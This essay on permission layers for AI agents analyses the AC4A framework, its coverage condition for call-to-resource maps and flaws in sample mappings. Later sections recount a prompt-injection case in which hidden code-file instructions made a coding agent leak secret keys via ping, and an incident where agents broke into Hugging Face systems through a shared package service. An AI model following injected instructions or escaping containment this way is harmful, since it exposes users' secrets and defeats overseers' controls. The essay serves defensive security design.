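# Trust boundaries between AI agents and the applications they act through

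## What a permission system for AI agents checks

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose actions and carries them out through other software, such as a calendar, a shop or a code host. A permission system sits between the agent and these applications and allows or refuses each action according to what the user has granted. Operating systems, phones and browsers have long restricted ordinary programs in this way, but agents mostly run without such fine-grained controls. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) describes agents' current access to applications as all or nothing: a user who wants an agent to add one event to a calendar must give it access to the entire calendar interface, which lets it read, alter or create events on any date.

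AC4A, the framework the two built at the University of Washington, divides this access into separate permissions. A *resource* is the data or capability that a permission protects, such as the events of June 2026. A *permission* pairs a resource with an operation, so reading June's events and changing them require separate permissions. The aim is *least privilege*, an old principle in computer security that a program should hold only the permissions it needs to do its job. An agent looking for a free hour in June needs permission to read June's events, but not to access July's or delete any.

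### From the request to the stored data

Suppose a user has granted exactly that, read access to June, and types "find a free hour in June".

The user decides both what task to give the agent and what permissions to grant it. The instruction leaves a great deal open, while the permissions limit what the agent can do. Sharma and Grossman imagine an agent that, when a user asks it to find room for a meeting, tries to make room by deleting existing events. The instruction doesn't forbid this, but the agent can't delete the events because the user hasn't granted it write permission.

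Next, the agent's language model turns the sentence into a concrete action, such as a call to an operation named "get events" with 1 June and 30 June as its arguments. A sound design does not rely on the model choosing well, because the model may misread the user or fall for *prompt injection*, which is text or images that someone has placed in what the agent reads to change what it does. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) compares the model to a computer user who falls for a phishing email. An operating system should stay secure whatever its users do, and likewise an agent's protections should hold even when an attacker controls the model.

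Before the call reaches the calendar, the *permission layer* intercepts it and compares it with the grant. The call contains the name of an operation and two dates, while the grant lists a resource and an operation on it (June, read). To compare them, the layer needs a *map* that translates calls into the resources and operations they involve. In AC4A, the application's developers write the map as a function that takes a call with its arguments and returns the permissions that suffice for it. If the map returns "June, read", the layer finds this in the grant and lets the call through. The layer decides whether to allow the call, but it relies on the developers' map to determine which permissions suffice.

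The application then runs the call. Its code determines which records to fetch, and neither the user nor the permission layer observes that step. The records the application returns to the agent may contain text that other people wrote, such as the description in a stranger's invitation, and the model reads that text before it picks its next action.

### Calls, clicks and the logged-in session

The agent in this example calls an API (application programming interface), a set of named operations that an application offers to other programs. Other agents work as a person does, by looking at a screen or web page and then clicking and typing. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares the two. Clicks work on almost any visible interface, but they depend on precise aim and timing, and the same motion may open a menu or confirm a deletion. API calls are often easier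 to log, but a single call usually carries more direct authority. The survey also distinguishes the action a model selects from the permission the system ends up exercising. A map from one to the other has to start from a name and some arguments for an API call, and from a position on the screen for a click.

Agents that operate a browser also start with much broader permissions. When a user logs in to a website, the site gives the browser a cookie, a small token that the browser attaches to later requests. The site treats any request carrying that token as coming from the user, and it generally has no separate account for the agent whose access it could restrict. On every site where the user is logged in, the agent can therefore read whatever the user can read and, if it can click and type, do whatever the user can do.

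Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven browser agents in January and February 2026. All seven gave answers that reflected the page as the logged-in user sees it, although ChatGPT Atlas in its "Agent Mode" did so only after the user had switched on a logged-in setting. Atlas in that mode and Claude for Chrome also read what the user had typed into a password field, which the screen shows only as dots. Copilot in Microsoft's Edge and the AI mode in Firefox could read pages but did not enter text into them, even when the user asked.

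Browsers defend against hostile pages with the *same-origin policy*, which prevents a page from one web origin (roughly, one site) from reading or altering pages from another. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) accordingly treats each site a user visits as a separate trust zone with its own private data. But the policy restricts pages, and an agent with the browser's own access can read pages from different sites.

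Google's design for Chrome puts a permission layer at this point. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a planning model that proposes which origins to visit. A separate gating function, which never sees untrusted web content, decides whether each origin is relevant to the task. The design distinguishes origins the agent may only read from those on which it may also act. Before a purchase, a payment or a message, the agent tries to stop and get the user's consent. However, the origin check applies to a whole site, so once the calendar's origin is on the list, the agent has the same access to June and July. Chrome's first version was coarser still and tracked only the origins on which the agent could both read and act.

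### Trusted and trustworthy

Security engineers call the components whose failure can break a guarantee the *trusted computing base*. Here, "trusted" means "we have no choice but to trust this system", as the blogger -dsr- (2016) puts it in *trusted, not necessarily trustworthy*. A *trustworthy* component deserves that reliance because it works or clearly reports an error, and does what it claims to do. A component can easily be trusted without being trustworthy, so designers try to keep the base small.

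*AgentKernel* (2026) examines which components must be trusted to constrain an agent that may behave adversarially, and places the agent itself outside the trusted base. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, among others, gives the fullest account. It makes no assumptions about the model's behaviour, so its security argument should hold even for a model with a hidden backdoor. It places the host operating system, the sandbox that isolates the agent, the policy, and the *reference monitor* inside the base. A reference monitor, such as the permission layer, permits or rejects each action according to the policy. If the system also labels data and tracks where it flows, the labels and the mechanisms behind them belong in the base too. The paper treats the model as a possible attacker of the base, so any interface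 the model can reach must withstand hostile use, as an operating system's kernel must withstand hostile programs.

Tools and their outputs generally stay outside the trusted computing base. The paper makes an exception for tool components that enforcement requires. This exception covers the map from calls to resources, because the layer cannot enforce anything without it. If the calendar's developers write their application's map, and other developers do the same, part of every connected application enters the trusted computing base. Sharma and Grossman accept this and state it as an assumption. Other designs are less clear about it. *Bounded Agents* (2026) lists its trusted parts: an identity provider, a policy decision point, an enforcement gateway, a signed policy configuration, an approval service and an audit store. It classes tool outputs as untrusted. The list has no separate entry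 for what the decision point uses to determine which data a call involves, though this may be part of the signed policy configuration.

There is disagreement about whether the base may also include a language model. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) observes that in many agent systems it already does, although the model's behaviour is probabilistic and hard to interpret. Chrome's design includes a second model, the "User Alignment Critic", which receives only metadata about each proposed action and can veto it; Parker describes it as a high-trust component. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* finds such a model unsatisfactory as the final authority, because nobody can specify precisely which actions it will refuse, and so nobody can prove that it enforces a policy. That objection seems right where a guarantee is needed, but a critic can still be an additional filter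 alongside deterministic checks and user confirmations, as it is in Chrome.

### Two rules from 1975

The standard for judging a permission layer dates from 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight design principles for protection mechanisms, including least privilege. Two of the other principles also bear directly on what a permission layer checks.

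The first is *complete mediation*: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." Saltzer and Schroeder regard it as the primary underpinning of a protection system. They say it requires a foolproof way of identifying the source of every request. They are also wary of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, since the authority may have changed in between.

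Saltzer and Schroeder require a system to identify the source of every request with certainty. With agents, it is harder to determine what a request will affect. Saltzer and Schroeder's first worked example shows why this could be left unstated. A hardware register holds a starting address and a length, and the hardware compares every memory reference with this range. The reference is itself an address, so the hardware checks the same thing the program will access. Saltzer and Schroeder also mention less direct cases, such as a program that asks a database for the average of numbers it may not read individually. They leave such indirect access to *protected subsystems*, which are programs that alone can access their internal data and that other programs may enter only at designated points. A calendar application is a protected subsystem in this sense, and the agent's permission layer is usually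 outside it.

The other rule, *fail-safe defaults*, is to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." The system denies access unless someone has granted it, which makes mistakes easier to notice. A faulty mechanism for granting access tends to refuse it, and somebody soon complains, whereas a faulty mechanism for excluding access tends to allow it, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

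A layer can follow both rules, checking every call and refusing by default, and still let an agent read July, because it checks each call under the description that the map supplies. The map therefore has to meet a condition too.

### The coverage condition

Let c be an action, and let three sets of permissions (pairs of a resource and an operation) describe the situation:

- T(c) is what c really touches when the application carries it out.
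- R(c) is what the map reports.
- G is what the user has granted.

The layer checks that R(c) ⊆ G, where ⊆ means "lies within". The user wants T(c) ⊆ G. The layer cannot test that directly, because T(c) depends on what happens inside the application after the layer has let the call through. Passing the check secures what the user wants, for every possible grant, only if T(c) ⊆ R(c):

1. Suppose that, for every G, R(c) ⊆ G implies T(c) ⊆ G.
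2. Take G = R(c). The check passes, since every set lies within itself.
3. By line 1, T(c) ⊆ G, and G is R(c), so T(c) ⊆ R(c).

Conversely, if T(c) ⊆ R(c) and R(c) ⊆ G, then T(c) ⊆ G. The requirement that T(c) ⊆ R(c) is the *coverage condition*, which means that the map must report at least everything an action touches.

Users who follow least privilege will tend to arrive at the grant in line 2, even though it may look contrived. When AC4A refuses an action, its dashboard shows the part of the reported need that the user has not yet granted, so the user can see what to add. A user who adds only that ends up with G = R(c) for that action. Careful grants therefore expose errors in a map that generous grants would hide.

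In this example, a calendar holds only June and July 2026. June ends on a Tuesday, so if the service returns whole weeks, a request for June also returns the first five days of July. A map that uses only the dates in the call would then report June alone, which is *under-reporting*. *Over-reporting* is the opposite error, where the call reads only June but the map reports both months. The table shows what the layer does in each case under the four possible grants of read access.

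| User has granted | Call reads both months, map reports June | Call reads June, map reports both months |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Refuses, correctly | Refuses, correctly |
| June | **Allows, and July leaks** | **Refuses needlessly** |
| July | Refuses, correctly | Refuses, correctly |
| June and July | Allows, correctly | Allows, correctly |

Each map goes wrong only in the row for the user who granted just June. Sharma and Grossman describe the same error with a call that reads from January to the middle of February while the map lists only January. AC4A would enforce the narrower, incorrect requirement and has no independent way to detect the error.

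Users are more likely to notice over-reporting than under-reporting, as Saltzer and Schroeder's argument for fail-safe defaults predicts. Over-reporting blocks their work. Under-reporting lets a call through without all the permissions it should need, and the user sees only the result, such as a free hour in June. Designers can therefore err on the side of reporting too much. For a call that covers the 46 days from 1 January to 15 February, AC4A lets a map report two whole months. This satisfies coverage, but it blocks the call if the user granted exactly those 46 days. A map that reported every resource for every call would never under-report, but it would block every call unless the user had granted access to everything.

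Coverage is also limited to what an action touches and doesn't include where the data goes afterwards. An agent with permission to read June's data and to send mail can mail that data to anyone. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* addresses this danger with information-flow control, which labels data and follows it through the system.

Two of that paper's cases show under-reporting outside the calendar. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asked for human approval before running many shell commands that could send data to unknown places, but it ran the network command "ping" without asking. A researcher hid instructions in a code file that made the agent read secret keys and then ping an address containing them. To look up the address, the computer sent it, keys included, to a server the attacker controlled. T(c) therefore included a transmission to a stranger, but the rule for ping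 did not report it as needing consent.

The second case is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents, during internal training and evaluation with some safeguards disabled, broke into systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI had restricted the agents' direct internet connections but let them use a shared service for fetching software packages. That service could make outbound requests on their behalf, which made it what security engineers call a confused deputy. The paper classes this as a failure of complete mediation, and maintains that containment was poorly implemented, not that it is futile. With the repair, however, the permission layer would refuse the agents their packages until somebody built a narrower service, because the existing one can send a request to any address on the internet and an R(c) that satisfies coverage has to include all of those addresses.

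## The argument for trusting the application

A permission layer that relies on a map has to get the map from someone, and AC4A gets it from the application, as Sharma and Grossman say in their threat model. They distrust the agent entirely, whether it is malicious, compromised or mistaken. They trust the framework itself and whoever grants the permissions, which is usually the user but in a company may be a supervisor or the legal department.

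They also trust applications to map API endpoints (the individual operations of an API) and web page elements accurately to the resources behind them. In their example, a calendar correctly identifies that a call to delete a day's entries needs write permission for that day. Finally, they trust applications not to leak or corrupt data, just as people trust the Unix file system.

Besides the map, the application's developers write a function that compares resources, because AC4A can't interpret a term like "June". The function takes a needed resource and a granted one, and returns whatever part of the need the grant doesn't cover. The layer applies it to each grant in turn and allows the action once nothing remains. For this check to be sound, the function has to return at least everything in the need that the grant doesn't cover. Sharma and Grossman say it is enough that the function never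 returns anything outside the original need. But a function that always returned the empty set would meet that condition, and an agent with read permission for a single day could then read the whole calendar.

The paper spends only a few sentences on why applications deserve this much trust. Spelled out, the argument would go something like this:

1. Users already trust the application with their data.
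2. The agent can reach that data only through the application.
3. The application's developers know its interface better than anyone else.
4. So a permission layer that believes the developers' map asks for no trust that users haven't already given.

The argument works best against the worry that a developer might be dishonest, and much less well against the worry that a developer might make honest mistakes. A calendar company that wanted to read July's events wouldn't need to falsify a map, because it already stores them.

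### Keeping data and describing an interface

People trust an application to do particular things. They trust a calendar to keep their events and to show them only to the right people. A company can do both well and still write a wrong map, because ordinary use of the calendar never involves the map. *CONTINUITY* (2026), a design for combining several security controls around an agent, trusts each cryptographic key only for its configured role, so a key that identifies one component can't also approve a release of data. AC4A's looser assumption extends the trust that users place in a company's storage to the company's description of its interface.

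The map also has to make a distinction that the application never needed before. The user is allowed to see both June and July, so a request for June that also returns a few days of July does no harm until the user gives an agent access to June alone. A calendar's good record is therefore weak evidence that its map is correct, because many of the errors that now matter used to be harmless, and nobody had much reason to look for them.

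A person at the screen also catches some mistakes that an agent may miss. Someone who clicks "view fare" and gets a booking confirmation will probably notice and try to cancel, while an agent may treat the confirmation as a normal result and continue. People miss mistakes too, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* warns that users may approve permission prompts they don't understand. But users of a popular calendar look at its screens every day and complain when something is wrong, whereas hardly any of them will ever read its map.

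### Other routes to the same data

An agent can often reach the same information in more than one way. An invitation to a July meeting may also be in the user's mailbox, where an agent with permission to read mail can find it without calling the calendar. The user's limit on July would then fail even if the calendar's map were perfect.

Sharma and Grossman raise a harder case within a single application. Suppose an agent may read this week's events but not next week's, and one of this week's events is labeled "weekly". The agent can infer that the event will happen again next week. Sharma and Grossman consider it debatable whether this is a flaw in the application's map, and leave the question outside the scope of enforcement. Under the coverage condition, the answer depends on whether T(c), what the call really touches, includes an event whose record the call never fetched. If T(c) includes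 such events, the map must report future weeks for every recurring event, and an agent with permission for only one week couldn't see the user's weekly meetings in it. Otherwise, the map can satisfy coverage even though the agent learns part of next week's schedule.

Agents also work across several applications, so an error in one map can do damage elsewhere. The AC4A paper demonstrates its framework on a flight booking that involves Outlook's calendar, the travel site Expedia and a payment wallet. If a travel site's map labelled a booking call as a search, an agent with permission only to search could buy a ticket with a card the site had on file. The user trusted the site to handle bookings the user made, not to label its calls correctly for an agent. The site's interests may differ from the user's here too, since it earns money from bookings and a map that requires fewer permissions will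 block fewer of them. There is no evidence that any travel company has written a map with this in mind, but the premise that users already trust the application doesn't rule it out.

### Who writes the map

Sharma and Grossman consider the application's developers the natural people to write an API map because they understand what each endpoint does. That seems right, but for web pages Sharma and Grossman also allow outsiders or a community to write the page configuration, since this doesn't require server access. They wrote a working configuration for Outlook Calendar without Microsoft's involvement.

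That is convenient, but it undercuts the argument for trust. Outlook's users have given their data to Microsoft, but they have not decided to trust two researchers at the University of Washington or whoever maintains the file after them. These outsiders also know the application only from what they can see of it. Sharma and Grossman acknowledge that such configurations are fragile and can go out of date when the page changes.

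*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) offers some evidence on how well outsiders can classify an application's tools from its public description alone. Yan had three people label 120 agent tools by the kinds of action they perform, and compared their labels with those of several automatic methods. Matching keywords in each tool's name and description produced exactly the right set of labels for 43.3% of the tools and the right main action for 78.3%. Sorting tools into broad read, write and admin scopes, similar to those that many online services use, produced the exact set for only 16.7%. Yan also reran a separate mapper on 20 tools, and five of the difficult ones received different action labels from one run to the next.

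These results all come from ordinary descriptions that were not meant to mislead. They are better evidence about quick guesses than about a careful map written by hand, and an exact-set error may mean an extra label as well as a missing one. Still, AC4A needs much finer answers, including which days of the calendar a call will read as well as whether the call reads or writes.

Developers can guess badly too. The AC4A paper illustrates a trustworthy application with a calendar that handles deletion correctly, but its example map for a calendar infers the operation from words in the endpoint's name and would classify an endpoint called "delete event" as a read.

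### The comparison with Unix

The comparison with the Unix file system is reasonable for storage but fits the map less well. Both the file system and the calendar have to keep data intact, and their users have little choice but to rely on them.

When a program on a Unix system opens a file, it gives the kernel, the core of the operating system, a path such as "/home/user/report.txt". The kernel finds the file at that path, checks whether the program may open it, and returns a handle to the file. Because the kernel resolves the name, checks the permission and serves the data, it doesn't need a separate description of what the request will touch. With AC4A, the layer relies on the map's description of the call while the calendar's server resolves the call separately, and nothing ensures that the two match.

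Janus, a Unix tool described in Garfinkel's *Traps and Pitfalls* (2003), also used the split arrangement. It confined a program by intercepting its requests to the kernel. Janus decided whether to allow each request, and the kernel carried out those it allowed. Interpreting the requests required some of the kernel's records and logic, so the developers copied these into Janus, and the copies turned out to be wrong in places. For instance, Janus kept its own record of which type of network connection each number referred to, but a program could reassign the numbers in a way the developers had overlooked. Experienced Unix programmers had written this code and several other people had reviewed it, but nobody found the mistake until a rewrite several years later.

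Garfinkel reports other problems that bear on agents. Programs could reach files through indirect routes that a monitor might not watch, and the file behind a path could change between Janus's check and the kernel's use of it. The best fix for the copied records and logic was to stop copying them, so Janus got a connection's type from the kernel and had the kernel resolve path names.

A permission layer for agents usually can't do this, because the calendar runs on a company's servers and may offer no way to ask which records a call would return. Zhou and Zhang's survey of the field, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), describes ZTAC, a system for confining coding agents that comes closer to the Unix arrangement. ZTAC identifies the target object before deciding whether to allow an operation, then checks at the moment of use that the operation reaches that same object. This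 requires some control over the place where the operation runs. The calendar company could provide that control by enforcing the June limit on its own server. It would first have to recognise the agent as separate from the user, and Zhou and Zhang note that the emerging industry standards for authorising agents support only coarse scopes.

The server can also change without notice. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which compares agents with operating systems, contrasts the kernel's fixed table of system calls with the natural-language descriptions of agent tools. Nobody can check such a description formally, and whoever runs the server can change it after installation. AC4A's API map is code, so the objection to natural language doesn't apply, but a change to the server can still make the map inaccurate. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a tool that starts to forward data to an outside service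 while its name and arguments stay the same. An unchanged map would then under-report what the tool does. Kernels change too, as Garfinkel points out, but a new kernel version includes its own permission checks.

AC4A also differs from Unix in that permission for a resource always covers everything below it in the application's hierarchy, whereas a Unix user can have permission for a directory but not for a file inside it. Sharma and Grossman count this as a benefit when applications evolve. For example, a calendar can add working hours as a new kind of data under each day, and existing permissions continue to work. But even if the map is entirely accurate, an agent with read access to June can then read the user's working hours in June, although the user granted that access before the category existed.

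### Replies in defence of AC4A

One argument for trusting the application is that every guarantee depends on trusting something. *Faramesh* (2026), a system that authorises agents' actions before they run, excludes tool implementations from its trusted computing base. But it assumes that the endpoints that carry out the actions obey its decisions, and it trusts its own "canonicalizer", which puts actions into a standard form for checking. The trusted base of *CONTINUITY* includes its mapping of components to roles and contracts, along with digests (short fingerprints) of approved tool manifests. *CONTINUITY* acknowledges that its design cannot repair a maliciously authorised root, the authority from which its other permissions derive. Even a design that distrusts applications, such as *AgentBound* (2025), which confines the servers that offer tools to agents, depends on an accurate list of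 what each server needs.

Zhou and Zhang reach a similar result more generally. For each group of mechanisms they survey, they name what the guarantee depends on, and for the group that includes AC4A this is chiefly the "application models". They also state a formal condition for preserving a user's limits. Let P be the approved policy, M(P) the credentials and rules that implement it, and E(M(P)) the effects those controls allow. Let α translate these effects into the policy's terms, and let ⟦P⟧ be everything the policy permits. Then:

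α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

They say software could check this automatically, but only under certain assumptions. One is that the translation from a call's arguments to resources may list too many resources but must not miss any. This is the coverage condition, so even a formal proof of this kind has to assume that the translation is adequate.

This reply correctly rebuts any demand that AC4A trust nobody, but it doesn't show that the application's map is a good thing to trust. AC4A also has to trust another map for every application the user connects.

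A second defence is that AC4A, even with an imperfect map, improves on the all-or-nothing access that agents have now. If the map under-reports, the agent gets some of the access it would have had anyway. But this defence holds only if users don't respond to the apparent protection by connecting agents to applications they would otherwise have kept away from them. Some users surely will, since a permission system is largely meant to let people delegate more safely.

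Sharma and Grossman rely most on the claim that access control is "necessary but insufficient" for security. Access control on ordinary computers doesn't stop phishing or buffer overflows (errors that let an attacker overwrite a program's memory), yet nobody would want a computer without it. Likewise, they claim only that AC4A enforces the permissions it receives, not that it prevents all unintended access. This is a fair answer to the criticism that AC4A doesn't stop prompt injection. It is a weaker answer when the map is wrong, because AC4A is supposed to keep an agent with permission for June out of July. Sharma and Grossman call the need to write and maintain accurate maps the most significant practical limitation of their framework, and leave tools for validating those maps to future work.

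## Mapping API calls to the data they touch

Before AC4A can check calls to an application, the application's developers must supply a tree of resource types, a list of operations and two functions. The *permission function* maps each call to the permissions it needs, and `resource_difference` computes which part of that need the granted permissions don't cover. Either function can be wrong even if the other is correct.

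### Trees and permissions

A *resource type tree* shows how an application's data is divided. The calendar tree that Sharma and Grossman use most has Year at the top, Month below it, and Day below Month. Developers refer to actual data by filling in values along a path from the top. `Year(2026)::Month(June)` stands for everything in June 2026, and adding `::Day(29)` narrows this to a single day. A question mark stands for every possible value, so `Year(?)::Month(January)` means January of every year.

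Whatever belongs to a child also belongs to its parent, so a grant for June covers 29 June. Siblings usually don't overlap, but they can. For example, a tree can group a credit card's transactions both by month and as "the last five". Developers can also build several trees for the same data, such as one that divides a calendar by date and another that divides it into intervals of Unix time (seconds since the start of 1970).

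Operations have no such structure. Most applications will probably use read, write and create. Write covers changing and deleting data, and create lets an agent add data without touching what already exists. AC4A treats these operations as unrelated, so write permission doesn't include read permission.

The framework also attaches no meaning to the values. Sharma and Grossman point out that it would accept a month called "Marchuary", which does no harm because no call will ever need it. Mismatched names are also harmless, but more annoying. The sample grant in Sharma and Grossman's code repository writes June as `Month(6)`, while the examples in their paper write `Month(June)`. Unless the developers' difference function treats these as the same month, AC4A will refuse a call that needs one if the user has granted only the other.

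Mistakes about operations can be more serious. Another sample grant in the repository gives an agent write permission for all credit cards in a wallet. According to the comment above it, the agent may add new cards but not view existing ones. Under the paper's convention, however, write permission also covers changing and deleting cards, so a user who relied on the comment could let an agent delete every card in the wallet.

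### The checking loop

When an agent makes a call, AC4A goes through these steps:

1. The permission function returns the permissions the call needs, each for a particular operation.
2. For each operation, AC4A collects the user's grants for that same operation. It also starts a list of what remains to be covered, which at first contains the whole need.
3. It takes the grants one at a time. It passes each item on the list to the difference function together with the grant, and replaces the item with whatever the function returns.
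4. If the list becomes empty, the grants cover that operation. If the grants run out first, AC4A refuses the call.
5. AC4A allows the call when the grants cover every operation it needs.

Sharma and Grossman ran these checks on a calendar agent that began with no permissions. A request for free time in June 2026 failed because no read grant covered June. After they granted read permission for June, the agent repeated the call and it succeeded. The table shows that call and two others under the same grant.

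| Request | Needed permission | Grants for that operation | Left on the list | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find free time in June | June 2026, read | June 2026 | Nothing | Allows |
| Find free time in July | July 2026, read | June 2026 | July 2026 | Refuses |
| Add an event on 29 June | 29 June 2026, create | None | 29 June 2026 | Refuses |

The last request fails even though 29 June is in June. The user granted permission to read, so AC4A doesn't consider that grant when a request needs permission to create.

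The loop can also combine grants. Suppose a call reads from 1 January to 15 February 2026, and the map correctly reports January and February. If the user has granted both months, the first pass removes January and the second removes February. With only January granted, February stays on the list and AC4A refuses the call.

But if the map reports only January, the first pass empties the list and the agent also receives 15 days of February. AC4A's log would look normal, because it records a need for January and a grant that covers it.

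Rounding up avoids this error, but besides blocking calls, it can make later grants too broad. When AC4A refuses the 46-day call, the dashboard shows 15 missing days of February if the map works in days, but all 28 if it rounds up to months. A user who then grants all 28 gives the agent 13 days it doesn't need, and AC4A keeps that permission until somebody removes it. Sharma and Grossman describe a related problem in which a user grants write permission for a date so that the agent can change one event, and the agent later uses it to delete another. They suggest permissions that expire after one use, but leave open who would decide when a permission should expire.

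Deleting a permission may not remove access if another grant overlaps it. If a user has already granted access to all of 2026, AC4A uses the difference function to flag a new grant for October as redundant. If the user grants October first and then all of 2026, both grants stay active. Deleting the October grant changes nothing, because the 2026 grant still covers October.

A setting determines how an agent responds to a refusal. The agent can ask the user for the missing permission, look for a way around the restriction, or have a language model draft a permission for the user to approve. In a fourth mode, "YOLO", the language model drafts the permission and applies it without asking. Sharma and Grossman say this mode is not secure and is only suitable for experiments or where an audit log is enough. An accurate map gives no protection in this mode, because the system grants whatever access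 the map shows is needed.

### What the difference function has to return

Sharma and Grossman want a difference function that "does not allow access to unauthorized resources". Their stated condition is that the function never returns anything outside the original need, but this is too weak to prevent unauthorized access.

In the paper's example, an agent needs three tags and has permission for the first. The function can safely return either the second and third tags, which is exact, or all three, which is cautious. A function that returned only the second tag would also stay within the original need, but AC4A would then release the third tag without permission once the user had granted the second.

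In the extreme case, where a function always returns nothing, a single grant for an operation allows every call that needs only that operation. Without such a grant, the loop never runs the function, so the need stays on the list.

Let N be a needed resource, H a granted one and D what the function returns. The condition that Sharma and Grossman state is D ⊆ N. The one that protects the user is

N \ H ⊆ D

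where N \ H means the part of N that lies outside H. Everything the agent needs and the grant doesn't cover has to remain. If the function meets this condition for every pair it receives, the whole loop is safe:

1. At the start, the list contains the entire need, so it contains every part of the need that no grant covers.
2. Suppose this is still true before some pass. Any part of the need that no grant covers is then in an item on the list, and it also lies outside the grant that AC4A is about to try. By the condition, the function returns it, so it stays on the list.
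3. The list therefore still contains every uncovered part at the end. If the list is empty, there are no uncovered parts, and the grants cover the whole need.

The condition D ⊆ N is still useful because it keeps the function from requiring data that the call doesn't need. This prevents some needless refusals, but it doesn't affect whether an agent can get too much data.

This looks like a wording error rather than a design flaw. The difference function Sharma and Grossman wrote for their tic-tac-toe demonstration, in which an agent needs permission to see past games, meets the stronger condition. It returns nothing when the grant names the needed game or all games, and returns the full need otherwise. But other developers will have to write their own functions, and some will work from the condition as stated.

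The slip also affects what Sharma and Grossman say about the order in which AC4A takes the grants. They warn that if a function over-approximates coverage, for example by rounding up intervals, the result may depend on that order, but they say the algorithm stays sound. That can't be right if "coverage" means what a grant covers, because a function that rounded a grant for 10 to 12 June up to the whole month would let the agent read data for 20 June. Rounding up is safe only for the part of the request that remains uncovered.

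The order in which AC4A applies grants can matter even when the function is safe. Suppose a function can cut a granted period off the front of a needed period, but otherwise returns the needed period whole. The agent needs all of June, and the user has granted the first half and the second half separately. If AC4A applies the first half first, 16 to 30 June remains, and the second grant removes it. If it applies the second half first, the function returns all of June. The other grant then removes only the first half, so AC4A refuses the call. Sharma and Grossman ask developers to avoid such functions. As long as a function meets the stronger condition, a bad order can at worst block a call that should have gone through.

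Some needs are hard to cover with separate grants. The function has to return a finite list of resources, and AC4A's notation can't express "every year except 2026". If a call needs `Year(?)` and the user has granted 2026, a safe function practically has to return `Year(?)` again. Similarly, in the tic-tac-toe demonstration, the call that lists games needs permission for all of them, so the agent is refused even if the user has granted access to the only game that exists.

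### From arguments to dates

An API map is easy to write when the arguments name the resource directly. To delete game 45, the agent passes the number 45, and the tic-tac-toe map turns it into write permission for game 45.

A call to delete a calendar event may contain only an internal ID, while the tree divides the calendar by date, so the map can't tell which date the call affects. The map could report that the call needs write permission for every year, but that would block any agent without control of the whole calendar. Developers could instead have the map look up the event first, but the event might move to another date between the lookup and the deletion. Garfinkel found the same gap between check and use with file paths on Unix. Moving an event from June to July is also hard to map, because the call changes both months and its arguments may include only the July date.

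Dates in the arguments help, but the map still has to handle periods correctly. Suppose a developer writes a map that calculates the end time from a start time and a duration, then compares start and end at each level of the tree. It builds one path from the start values and stops at the first level where start and end differ. The developer has to decide whether to keep that level in the path. The table compares both choices with a map that lists every day.

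| Call | Keeps the differing level | Drops the differing level | Lists every day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event from 11 p.m. on 30 June to 1 a.m. on 1 July | June | All of 2026 | 30 June and 1 July |
| Read 1 to 15 June | **1 June** | June | 15 days |
| Read 1 January to 15 February | **January** | All of 2026 | 46 days |

The first version is dangerous. An agent with read permission for 1 June could read fifteen days, and one with create permission for June could add an event that runs into July. The entry for the 46-day call is the mistaken report that Sharma and Grossman give as their example of a bad map. The second version covers everything in these three cases, but it requires a year's permission for a two-hour event. It would also have nothing to report for a party that starts on New Year's Eve and ends after midnight, because the start and end years differ.

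Developers can fix this by listing every day, because AC4A lets a permission function return a set of permissions. If the list gets long, they can use a broader permission instead. But the framework doesn't warn them about the single-path mistake.

Time zones can cause the same kind of error at the edges of a date range. One of Sharma and Grossman's examples describes an interval in Unix time as 9 to 10 October 2023. Its endpoints are midnight in Coordinated Universal Time, so in Seattle, where they work, the interval begins at 5 p.m. on 8 October. If a calendar's server treats "30 June" as a day in universal time, a user in Tokyo who asks for that day will also get events up to 9 a.m. on 1 July, but a map based only on the date will list only June.

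The map must account for the data an API call returns as well as its arguments. A call that changes a record often returns the updated record. Because AC4A separates read and write access, the map must include both for such a call. If it includes only write, an agent that is allowed to change an event but not read it can make a trivial change and read the event in the reply.

### Guessing the operation from the name

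Sharma and Grossman's sample maps determine the operation from words in the endpoint's name. The tic-tac-toe map checks for "delete" and classifies every other endpoint as a read. The calendar map checks for "reserve", "create" or "add", then for "update", "edit" or "modify", and otherwise defaults to read.

Suppose a real calendar used the example calendar's two verb lists to identify create and write calls. `delete_event` would count as a read, so an agent with read permission for June could delete an event if the call gave a date in June. Adding "delete" to the second list would fix that case, but the developers would also have to add "cancel", "clear", "merge" and any other such verb introduced later.

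A word can also match by accident. `get_address` contains "add", so this map would classify it as a create. An agent with read permission couldn't make the call, while an agent allowed only to create things could read the address. `update_address` contains words from both lists, but the map checks for "add" first and would again classify the call as a create. An agent allowed only to add entries could then change existing ones. If the developers of a payment wallet used the same lists, `get_credit_card` would count as a write because "credit" ends in "edit".

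These are sample functions, so it would be unfair to judge the framework by them. But real products also use names this way, even though a name is weak evidence of what a program does. PolicyLayer, which sells a gateway between agents and their tools, rates a tool called `get_calendar` as read-only. It cites the prefix "get_" and the tool's description, which mentions retrieving hearings, deadlines and meetings. The rating may well be correct, and PolicyLayer's recommended rule blocks anything it doesn't explicitly allow.

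An application's own developers can write the required permission next to each operation, so they don't need to guess it. The code of CiviCRM, an open-source system that charities use to manage their contacts, lists the minimum permissions for each kind of record and action. For example, creating a contact requires permission to add contacts, and deleting one requires permission to delete them. A developer can still write the wrong entry, but a colleague can check the list line by line without considering every name that might contain "add".

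### Calls that nobody has mapped

AC4A checks each operation that the permission function returns. If the function returns an empty set, AC4A has nothing to check and allows the call, even for an agent with no permissions. If a developer implements the function as a map that returns nothing for unfamiliar names, any agent can call the endpoints that aren't in the map yet.

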